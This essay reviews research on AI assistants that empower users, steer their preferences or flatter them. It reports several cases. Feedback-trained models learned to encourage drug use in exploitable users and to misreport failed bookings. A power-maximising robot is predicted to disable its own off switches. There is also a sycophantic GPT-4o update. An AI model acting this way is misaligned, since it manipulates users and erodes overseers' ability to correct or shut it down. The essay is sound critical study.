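Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then solves a different problem from the programmer's. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces Empower, a method that trains the assistant to write the obvious part and stop at the programmer's next real choice.

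The training needs finished programs but no ratings. The researchers cut each program at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) after the cut was, given the code before it. The model doesn't see the problem the program is meant to solve. Multiplying the estimates gives the likelihood of the stretch up to that point. The researchers keep the longest stretch whose likelihood stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to produce exactly that stretch.

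Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three finish a line that reads the input, and the fourth begins a sort where the programmer could have written a loop. Their running product is 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and then 0.27. In the simulations the threshold was 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, so the assistant would learn to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

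The method relies on the fact that a token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than its own entropy. Typing a predictable token therefore gives the programmer little influence, and if the assistant types it for her, her next keystrokes have more. But a token can also be hard to guess and still make no difference to the rest of the program, like the name of a variable.

In the main simulation, the language model Gemma-3-27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The baselines included untrained assistants, some limited to 10 or 20 tokens per suggestion, and assistants trained to continue for a fixed or random number of tokens. Empower solved more problems than any of them. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, it more than doubled the success rate of the strongest baseline, and Ellis and colleagues put the average gain over a trained baseline at 192%. Gemma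 had also written the 4,138 programs used to train the assistant, but Empower still solved more problems than the baselines when a different model played the programmer.

Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. The baseline assistant was the same Llama model without the training, limited to 20 tokens.

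| | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

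People evidently liked the quieter assistant, but we can't tell from the study whether they liked it because it stopped at decisions or because it suggested less. The version they used also had a much lower threshold, 2^(−4) or about 0.06. The fourth token in the example would pass it, so this version learned to keep writing past some real choices.

Predictability is also a poor guide to which decisions a person should make themselves. If an assistant trained this way on letters could easily predict from Hanna's messages that she would refuse, it would write the refusal for her. Programmers will usually welcome this kind of help with boilerplate code, but Hanna may want to decide for herself what to say in a letter about her father.

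### More options than anyone wants

Making a choice usually closes off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. Nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. Accepting would likewise end Hanna's chance to decline, so an assistant that only maximised her empowerment would have a reason to keep getting the deadline moved.

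Empowerment also depends on which outcomes the designers count as different. Suppose one version of the assistant lets Hanna accept, decline, ask for more time or propose working half the week from home (2 bits), while another always sends an acceptance but lets her choose among 32 typefaces and 32 colours (10 bits). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that maximising empowerment can lead an assistant to give a person broad influence over things that don't matter instead of an interface through which she could reach every goal she might have. Designers could leave typefaces out of the count, but then they would be judging what matters to people, which the method was supposed to avoid.

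The number of bits also doesn't measure whether an action does what the person meant. If the "accept" button sends a refusal and the "refuse" button sends an acceptance, her choice still determines the outcome, and the mutual information is still 1 bit.

### Counting goals she could reach

Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote that proof, proposes a rival measure with Potham in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). It counts the goals a person could attain, whichever of them she actually has. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and her expectations of other people. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Two goals she is certain to reach give 1 bit, while four goals that she has a 50% chance of reaching each give log₂(4 × ¼)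 = 0 bits in total. Someone who doesn't know that the buttons are swapped reaches neither goal by using them, so the buttons give her no power.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a revised version from explicit axioms and use it to answer the objection about too many options. Suppose Hanna is choosing a carer from a list on which one option is worth 1 to her and the others are worth 0. She picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), with β = 2.

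| Options on the list | Empowerment | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power in Heitzig and Potham's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 2.6 bits | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 28% | 0.65 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would always lengthen the list, but on this measure the best length is about e^β − 1, which is six here. That length again depends on β, which the assistant has to estimate.

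The measure also gives the assistant a reason to ask before acting, apart from any doubt about what Hanna wants. Suppose she gives the wrong order one time in ten, each exchange reduces the value by 1%, and a failed confirmation starts the process again. If the assistant obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she meant is 0.89. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958, so the assistant asks once and then obeys.

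This calculation doesn't include the probability that the assistant can predict Hanna's decision. Even if the assistant were certain that she would refuse, it would score lower on this measure if she could no longer accept. That comes close to counting the loss d from not having decided.

### Other people in the same house

Giving Hanna more options can leave someone else with fewer. Her assistant might book the only good carer for every weekend she could travel, leaving a neighbour without one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied such effects in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using five-by-five grids containing a user, an assistant and a bystander. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant moved at random. The table gives the share of 100 random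 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants occupied the bystander's goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant moving at random would sometimes free the bystander by chance, so the percentages include failures to help as well as active harm. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants inferring goals froze the bystander because they treated its movements as interference. The empowerment assistants already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

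These simulations are simple, but they are evidence against the idea that focusing on the user's goals is better for everyone else. Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward.

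If people's power is simply added up, a large gain for one person can still outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power so that one person's gain can't outweigh the loss of another's last real choice. In the simplest version, the total is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−power) over everyone concerned. If Hanna and her father have 1 bit each, the total is −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If he drops to 0 bits, his term alone is 1, and the total is negative however much power she gains. A single setting determines how many other people would have to gain before their gains outweighed such a loss.

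### An assistant that protects its own usefulness

Heitzig and Potham want a machine to maximise this total over the long term, counting later power somewhat less than present power. Their machine favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because the measure may miss something important about power. In their 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from the rest of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without estimating where the person wanted to go.

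The analysis also predicts some unwelcome behaviour. If the robot had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable only the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It might disable the pause button too if the person could do much less while it was paused. So as Hanna came to depend more on such an assistant, it would have a stronger reason to stop her from switching it off. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if true ones would make them cooperate less well, and it might withhold things Hanna could use to harm herself.

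Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, so they may not be undesirable. That reply is circular because it relies on the measure being questioned. Deceiving people overrides their judgement even if they reach more of their goals afterwards. Their practical suggestions are better. Designers could penalise the robot for misleading people about each other. They could also have it assume that it may one day malfunction, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the approach with real people, and they call for independent researchers to try to make it fail.

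### What the count leaves out

The measure draws on the capability approach, but it replaces Nussbaum's list of central capabilities with a count of every condition a person might want. This avoids deciding for Hanna what matters, but it also means that living near her father and owning a red kettle each count as one goal. Empowerment also doesn't measure false beliefs or inauthentic judgements, so it differs from the situational disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues study.

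An assistant guided only by such a count can keep both answers available to Hanna until Friday. If taking the job and staying are on a par, that may be much of what she needs. But the assistant can't tell her whether she is staying out of love or fear. Heitzig and Potham expect their kind of assistant to offer useful information and teach people skills, though they call this an intuition and haven't proved it.

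They also propose a middle course, in which the assistant gradually forms beliefs about a person's actual goals and gives more weight to the likelier ones. The designers could set how fast it forms these beliefs and how fast it forgets them. The assistant could then put the carers who suit Hanna's father on her list of six, but it would again rely on its own model of her to decide which options she sees.

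## When the assistant changes the person it is learning from

An assistant that decides which options Hanna sees can also change what she wants. If it shows her flats near the new office first every evening, she may grow attached to a life there that she had barely imagined before. This would be an induced preference change, meaning a change in a person's preferences caused by the assistant's behaviour. The assistance game doesn't model such changes, because it assumes that the human's goal θ stays fixed while the machine learns it. If θ can change, a machine rewarded for satisfying someone's preferences can score better either by learning what she wants and providing it, or by making her want something that is easier to provide.

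### A reward function that can move

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a model without a fixed goal, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped develop the assistance game, also worked on this model. Like the assistance game, it has states, actions and a rule for how the world changes, but θ can change too. Here θ covers everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. After an action a, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint probability of the next state s′ and the next θ′. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, so the same event can score differently after she changes.

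Designers could treat θ as another part of the state, like the weather or her bank balance, and solve the problem with the usual methods. They would still have to choose which θ to use to score each event, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics doesn't determine this choice.

Suppose Hanna's assistant also picks what she listens to in the evening. She likes radio documentaries, and a week of them is worth 5 by her present standards. The assistant could instead play her short clips of celebrity quarrels until she prefers those. A week of clips would be worth 9 by her later standards but only 2 by her present ones.

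| Whose standards count | Leaving her tastes alone | Shifting them | The assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self's | 5 | 2 | Leave them alone |
| Those she ends up with | 5 | 9 | Shift them |
| Both, and each must accept | Accepted | Her earlier self refuses | Leave them alone |

Many systems follow a fourth rule and score each moment by the standards she has at that moment. The clips then score 2 in the first week and 9 in every later week, while the documentaries score 5 every week. Over one week the documentaries score higher, 5 to 2, but over two weeks the clips do, 11 to 10. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when a person has two possible sets of standards, a machine that plans far enough ahead will bring about a change from one to the other if the average reward afterwards is higher than any it could achieve without the change. The researchers think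 recommender systems trained on long-run clicks come close to following this rule.

Making the machine plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because users lose trust later. One that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

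### What each rule gets wrong

The same numbers could describe chamber music instead of clips. Hanna finds the music dull, so a week of it is worth 2 to her, but after three months of listening she would love it and score it 9. Most people would judge the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues point out that in their own examples, too, a new story can reverse our intuitions without changing anything in the model.

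An assistant that judges by Hanna's earlier self would block both the clips and the chamber music. This rule can also preserve a bad initial preference. If Hanna already loved the clips when she installed the assistant, it would keep supplying them and revive her interest if it faded. The rule doesn't even guarantee that her tastes stay the same. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judged by his first ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he was unhappy.

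Judging by the later self allows the chamber music, but it also allows the assistant to use any other method she approves of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human comparisons to this rule. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can earn approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that every self must accept the assistant's plan. A plan qualifies if every self the person could become would score it at least as high as the assistant doing nothing. The assistant then picks a qualifying plan that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Suppose the clip-loving Hanna would give documentaries a score of 1. A documentary series about a feuding film studio might be worth 6 to her present self and 4 to the clip-loving one, so it qualifies.

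This test may rule out almost every other plan. A series on medieval drainage fails because, although it is worth 7 to Hanna now, it would be worth 0 to her if she came to love clips. It fails even though she might come to love clips only if an assistant manipulated her. In several of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only plan that passes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be very useful. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person's preferences should count.

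### Models that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training actually produces such strategies. They trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were played by other language models. In each round, the assistant talked with these users, they rated it, and training pushed it towards the answers they had liked.

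The researchers built four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The third had users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the fourth had users with strong political views. Before this training, the model was almost entirely harmless, except in some of the cases where users were unsure. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes, when a booking failed, it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

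Most people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so in a further test only 2% of the therapy users rewarded this, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

The obvious remedies helped only in some cases. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Those tests had barely detected the problem anyway, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored no differently from the original. Before training, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, the assistant then stopped lying about its bookings and instead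 learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but the result is still a reason to worry about letting an assistant act on its own view of what is good for a person.

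The experiments show that training on ratings alone can teach an assistant to manipulate users. They don't show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and describe the setting with the undecided users as unrealistic. Most of the learned strategies exploited a weakness the users already had. Only the undecided users came close to an induced preference change. The assistant made them more likely to do the harmful thing, they enjoyed it, and they gave higher ratings afterwards.

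A much milder form of this reached the public about half a year later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in trials had rated it well, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

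### How a small bias in ratings grows

A single sycophantic conversation rarely changes what anyone wants. But an assistant that agrees with Hanna gives her less reason to reconsider, and over months this can strengthen her initial beliefs. Researchers understand the causes of sycophancy better than those of subtler influence.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how training on human comparisons can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose Hanna wrongly believes that her father will lose his care allowance if she moves. Before this training, a model agrees with her in 40% of its answers. Raters who see an agreeing answer next to a correcting one choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, odds of 1.5 to 1. A preference model fitted to these choices scores the agreeing answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

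Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), where k is how hard the developers optimise, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If all agreeing answers get the same reward, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of k. The model agrees with Hanna's mistake 50% of the time at k = 1, 60% at k = 2 and 69% at k = 3. If raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would have dropped to 31% at k = 1.

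Raters may favour answers that agree with a user's mistake because agreement sounds kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up buttons, but they did not test this. For each of a set of questions containing a user's error, they generated 128 answers, half agreeing with the error and half correcting it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they then used a reward model to select the best of several answers, selecting from a larger number increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

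Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that endorse a false belief. In Hanna's case, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias exactly. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses. It only stops sycophancy from growing, so the model would still agree with Hanna 40% of the time.

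### Much of it comes earlier

That remaining 40% may be the larger part of the problem. Between pre-training and the comparison stage, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage. One of their three measures of sycophancy was how far a model validates users, avoids direct advice and accepts their framing of a personal problem. Scores on this measure rose from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84% after training on example answers. The comparison stage then changed them by at most 4 points.

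The comparison stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After training on the example answers alone, the models already showed at least 92% as much sycophancy as they did after the comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' taste for flattery. That seems right for these models, but human approval could still be an indirect cause if other preference-trained assistants wrote some of the example answers.

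*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports two behaviours with different origins. The researchers gave 13 versions of five open model families multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly each model favoured its own answer over a wrong one. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer and measured how much this lead shrank. A model changes its answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the original lead. If the sentence reduces the lead by 4, a model with a lead of 3 changes its answer and one with a lead of 6 keeps it, although the sentence influenced both equally.

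After pre-training alone, models already followed claims made in the question, and they followed a professor's claim more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly made them more resistant to such claims, but the fully trained models gave in more often when a user objected to their answer. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models with only pre-training mostly kept their correct answers, while the fully trained versions gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, the fully trained versions switched to it in 61–100% of cases, and for most of them, confidence in the original answer made little difference.

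The two studies have conflicting results for models fresh from pre-training. Yang and colleagues found that these models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time when challenged, more often than after later training. But they used a series of increasingly forceful arguments, ending with citations, and graded free-text answers, whereas Yao and colleagues objected in one bare sentence and read a single-letter answer. Both studies cover small models that answer without extended reasoning, so neither establishes what happens in the largest assistants.

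### Training that reduces it

A good assistant should change its answer when Hanna gives it evidence and keep it when she is merely annoyed. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into training by splitting the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, using the supplied context, staying consistent, not agreeing for its own sake, and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five base models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a separate test in which the user suggests an answer, a kind of pressure not included in the training.

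Developers report progress on personal advice too. In Anthropic's figures, quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained its newer models on invented relationship cases, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy about relationships as Opus 4.6 and also improved on other subjects. For this comparison, Anthropic replayed real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and graded each model's continuation itself. If some of those failures were Opus 4.6's own, this choice of conversations favours Opus 4.7.

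These results are encouraging, but they all measure whether the assistant keeps its position when challenged. An assistant could score perfectly and still change Hanna's tastes over a year by mentioning some things and not others. People's approval wouldn't reveal this, since Sharma and colleagues found that users rate potentially disempowering conversations above average. Edelman and colleagues add that a ranking of someone's preferences can't show whether their values changed in a way they would endorse on reflection or drifted under pressure.

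### Education changes people too

People often welcome being changed by others, and an assistant's influence can be welcome too. Teachers change what their pupils enjoy, and a friend's frank advice can change what Hanna hopes for. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests to distinguish this kind of influence from manipulation.

One test is openness, which Hanna's assistant fails if its influence would stop working once she knew about it. An example is bringing up her father's second fall each time she opens a flat listing. Daniel Susser and colleagues hold that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, but *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) follows Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who think people can be manipulated while fully aware of it. Anyone who has given in to an obvious guilt trip will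 probably agree. The openness test can also rule out too much, because people absorb a lot from parents and friends without noticing, and much of it is good for them.

Cass Sunstein asks instead whether influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. Guilt trips fail this test, as they should, but so does most influence that leads someone to love chamber music, because people rarely come to love a string quartet through reasoning. A system can also change someone a great deal while giving only good reasons, by choosing which ones to present.

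Consent seems more promising for tastes. People have preferences about how their preferences change, and they usually welcome changes they start themselves. If Hanna asks her assistant to help her enjoy chamber music, the three months of quartets that follow are her own choice. But consent can result from earlier manipulation, as when an assistant draws someone into conspiracy theories and that person then asks for more of them. Consent can also conflict with what the person wants later. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. This is sensible, but someone still has to judge how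 strong each of Alice's wishes is.

A person could also look back and say whether she endorses the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines this endorsement by the preferences she has when she evaluates the change, and accepts that her answer depends on when she does so. Hanna might regret the move after six lonely months and be glad of it after three years. A larger difficulty is that the assistant's influence helped shape the preferences she judges with. If it led Hanna to love celebrity clips, she may reflect carefully and still approve of how she came to love them. The test improves if she also learns exactly what the assistant did and why. This brings it close to John Christman's view that whether a desire is one's own depends partly on its history. Even then, a thorough enough influence could leave her untroubled by what she learns.

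The last proposal compares Hanna with the person she would have become if the assistant had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how her standards would have developed in that case. One of their rules scores each action by the standards she might then have had, weighted by their probability. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Hanna would have drifted into celebrity clips on her own. Leaving her tastes alone then scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, and shifting them scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. The assistant would shift her tastes even though she would most likely have kept them.

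A stricter rule forbids the assistant from changing that 30% chance at all, even by teaching her something that lowers it. Both rules assume that the way she would develop without the assistant is a good standard, but advertisers, her brother and twenty years of low expectations would still influence her. Once she has used the assistant every day for five years, nobody can say what she would have been like without it.

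The tests fail in different cases, so an assistant could use several together. Suppose it tells Hanna that two weeks in the new city might change her mind, and explains why. She agrees to go, comes back wanting the job, and later still thinks the trip was a good idea. The assistant's influence seems legitimate because it was open, she consented, and she endorses the result, even though she would not have gone without the suggestion. But two weeks at her father's house might have changed her mind the other way, and she would have approved of that too. The assistant chose which trip to suggest, so it should at least have told her about both.

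## What a person and an AI must know to recognise each other honestly

Even if the assistant tells Hanna about both trips, she still has to decide whether to believe its reasons for suggesting them. The assistant has a similar problem, because a message from her account saying she will stay might have come from her brother. Each acts on a picture of the other that could be wrong. Philosophers who write about recognition study what it takes for people to get this right. To recognise someone, in this sense, is to treat them as a source of judgements and claims that count, and not only as something to predict or use.

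### Hegel's master and his slave

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* traces the modern idea to Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who argued in 1796 that a person becomes conscious of herself as free only when someone else addresses her. She understands that the other person's words express a free will, and so comes to understand her own words the same way. She must then grant the other person as much freedom as she claims for herself, provided the other does the same.

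In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel turned this meeting into a struggle in which two people fight to prove that their freedom matters more to them than their lives. If one of them dies, the survivor has nobody left to recognise him. If one gives in and becomes a slave, the master still doesn't get the recognition he wanted, because it comes only from someone he doesn't regard as a competent judge. Hegel's solution is a system of rights under which each recognises the other.

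Hanna could end up in a mild version of the master's position. If her assistant agrees with whatever she says, its agreement can't reassure her, since it would have agreed with the opposite too.

Hegel distinguished several levels of recognition, and Honneth (1998), in *Recognition*, suggests that a similar threefold distinction can support a modern ethics. For Honneth, the love of family and friends gives a person basic confidence in herself, equal rights give her self-respect, and other people's esteem for her accomplishments gives her self-esteem. An assistant that helps with Hanna's decision mostly affects her self-respect, because it can respect or ignore her right to make that decision.

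The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow sense of recognition, which has to be mutual, from a wide one. In the wide sense, people can recognise anything with a valuable feature, including animals and landscapes, by giving it proper regard. Much of the disagreement about recognising AI depends on which sense people have in mind.

### Whether an AI can take part

On the narrow view, recognition requires both parties to be self-conscious. Each must be able to grasp that the other is free and equal, and that this obliges them both. Monti et al. (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, apply a requirement of this kind to companion apps such as Replika. They argue that these apps invite emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible", and that this subtly dehumanises users. They draw partly on autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience,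 so their evidence shows what can happen to a user but not how often.

Some philosophers go further and think that people who address a chatbot as if it could hold them to account fail to respect themselves, because the respect only goes one way. This criticism seems excessive for a "thank you" typed out of habit, but it is more convincing if Hanna starts to feel that she owes the assistant an explanation for ignoring its advice.

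Nobody has shown that an AI system could never be self-conscious, so we can't call it impossible. But an assistant can wrong Hanna even if it isn't conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that institutions can disrespect people, because they express and reinforce the attitudes of those who designed them. A benefits form with no space for a daughter's unpaid care disregards her, even though a form isn't conscious. An assistant would disregard Hanna in the same way if it filed her evenings with her father under "free time".

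A second view holds that a limited, functional kind of recognition is possible without self-consciousness on both sides. Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe recognition as acknowledging the other as an individual, and look for it in behaviour. They cite researchers who admitted that their robots had until recently treated people only as obstacles. A better robot would pick up cues about where a person is heading and whether she has seen it. When two partners carry a table, each one's movements have to depend on the other's. Brinck and Balkenius think attention through gaze, voice and touch is enough for this kind of cooperation, so designers don't need to make people fond of the robot.

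Researchers can test this view, but it doesn't distinguish recognition from salesmanship, since a good salesman also adapts closely to his customer. The difference is whether the other person's refusal counts as a reason to stop or only as information about what to try next.

The third view starts from the role an AI plays. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) observes that people judge behaviour by the relationship it occurs in. A boss may give an employee orders, for example, but not the reverse. The paper sorts what relationships do for people into four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In its example, someone tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and recommends looking elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure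 in a mental-health app but might be a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

Earp and colleagues don't assume that human norms apply unchanged to relationships with AI. AI systems probably lack conscious experience, they don't get tired, and the company that provides them is a third party that shapes every exchange. A friend who answers Hanna at three in the morning has given up sleep for her. The assistant doesn't need sleep, so its answer at that hour isn't evidence of devotion, though it may still help.

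The third view gives the most practical guidance, but it can't entirely replace the other two. Whether a system can care for someone or only produce caring words depends partly on what the system is. Companies also choose the roles, and selling a product as a friend doesn't give a company the permissions people give their friends.

Hanna doesn't have to settle this dispute by Friday. Even if the assistant is only a tool, she needs it to represent her correctly and let her choose her own goals. She also needs to know what kind of thing it is and whether she can believe what it tells her about itself. To serve her well, the assistant needs some grounds for believing what she tells it.

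### Her authority over her own ends

An accurate picture of Hanna meets only half of the first condition. The other half is recognising her, which according to the philosopher Robert Brandom means taking her as able to make commitments, bear responsibility and exercise authority. Accurate prediction doesn't require this, just as a meteorologist can predict a storm precisely without granting it any authority. Honneth warns of a "forgetfulness of recognition", in which social practices lead people to perceive others merely as objects. A detailed profile could encourage the same forgetfulness in an assistant's design, because Hanna's own statements seem to add less as the predictions improve.

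So far, the simulations by Park and colleagues and the digital twins by Peng and colleagues have often been wrong about individuals. An assistant should therefore treat its picture of Hanna as a guess, even on questions where she has no special authority.

Hanna has authority over her own goals, but much less over the facts. If she says that her work matters more to her than living nearby, the assistant should take her word for it. If she says that the care allowance will stop, the assistant should look up the rules. This fits Brandom's account, which includes responsibility as well as authority, because treating Hanna as someone who can be wrong and can answer for it is also a way of taking her seriously.

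She also knows things that aren't in the records. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that a trustworthy system must resist epistemic injustice, which philosophers define as the systematic downgrading of people's credibility, concepts or experience. Suppose Hanna mentions that her father hides his falls, and the assistant still plans for two falls because the hospital letters record two. It has discounted the one person who was in a position to know, and its number is probably wrong too.

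In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) tried to produce something like recognition with instructions alone. He told an AI tutor to treat the learner as an autonomous subject and compared its teaching with that of a tutor without this instruction. Across three language models, the instruction raised the tutors' scores by 1.34 to 1.92 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average session with the instruction scored higher than roughly 91% to 97% of the sessions without it. Most of the gain came from improving the worst teaching.

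Those effects are very large, but no human took part. Language models played both the tutor and the learner, and a language model judged the results. The experiment shows that an instruction can reliably change how a tutor writes, at least as judged by another model, but not whether a human student would learn more or feel taken seriously.

Magee's account of working with Claude Code, a programming assistant, may be more informative. The assistant built the tutor, ran the evaluation and wrote the accompanying paper. Early on, the project slid into p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. The assistant went along with this and never suggested a major correction, though it drew up a thorough plan to fix the problem once Magee raised it. It followed his lead faithfully and sometimes challenged him, but he couldn't rely on it to tell him when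 his method was working against his aim of finding the truth.

A better test of the first condition would measure whether an assistant accepts people's decisions, separately from how accurately it predicts them. Researchers could collect decisions for which an assistant predicts one choice with 95% confidence, have the person announce the other, and count how often the assistant carries out the announced choice without asking for a justification.

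### What it is, what it doesn't know and which way it leans

The second condition is that Hanna knows at least that she is dealing with a program, that a company trained it, and that its warmth is partly a product decision. Brinck and Balkenius object to robots that imitate feelings because such robots deceptively offer people an emotional relationship. They blame the designers, not the machines. The objection holds whatever turns out to be true about machine feelings. If the assistant writes that it has been worrying about Hanna all day, but no process has run since her last message, the sentence misleads her.

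She also needs to know where its knowledge stops. Karnatak and colleagues call the relevant quality epistemic humility, by which they mean something more specific than general modesty. Hanna learns nothing from "I may be wrong", but "I only have last year's leaflet on the care allowance, so ring the council before you sign" tells her what the gap is and what to do about it. The assistant also has to maintain the warning throughout the conversation. If she replies "so it's fine, then?" and it says yes, it has dropped the warning just when she was about to rely on the answer. Humility is separate from accuracy, since a system can be right but overstate its certainty, or be wrong after giving a proper warning.

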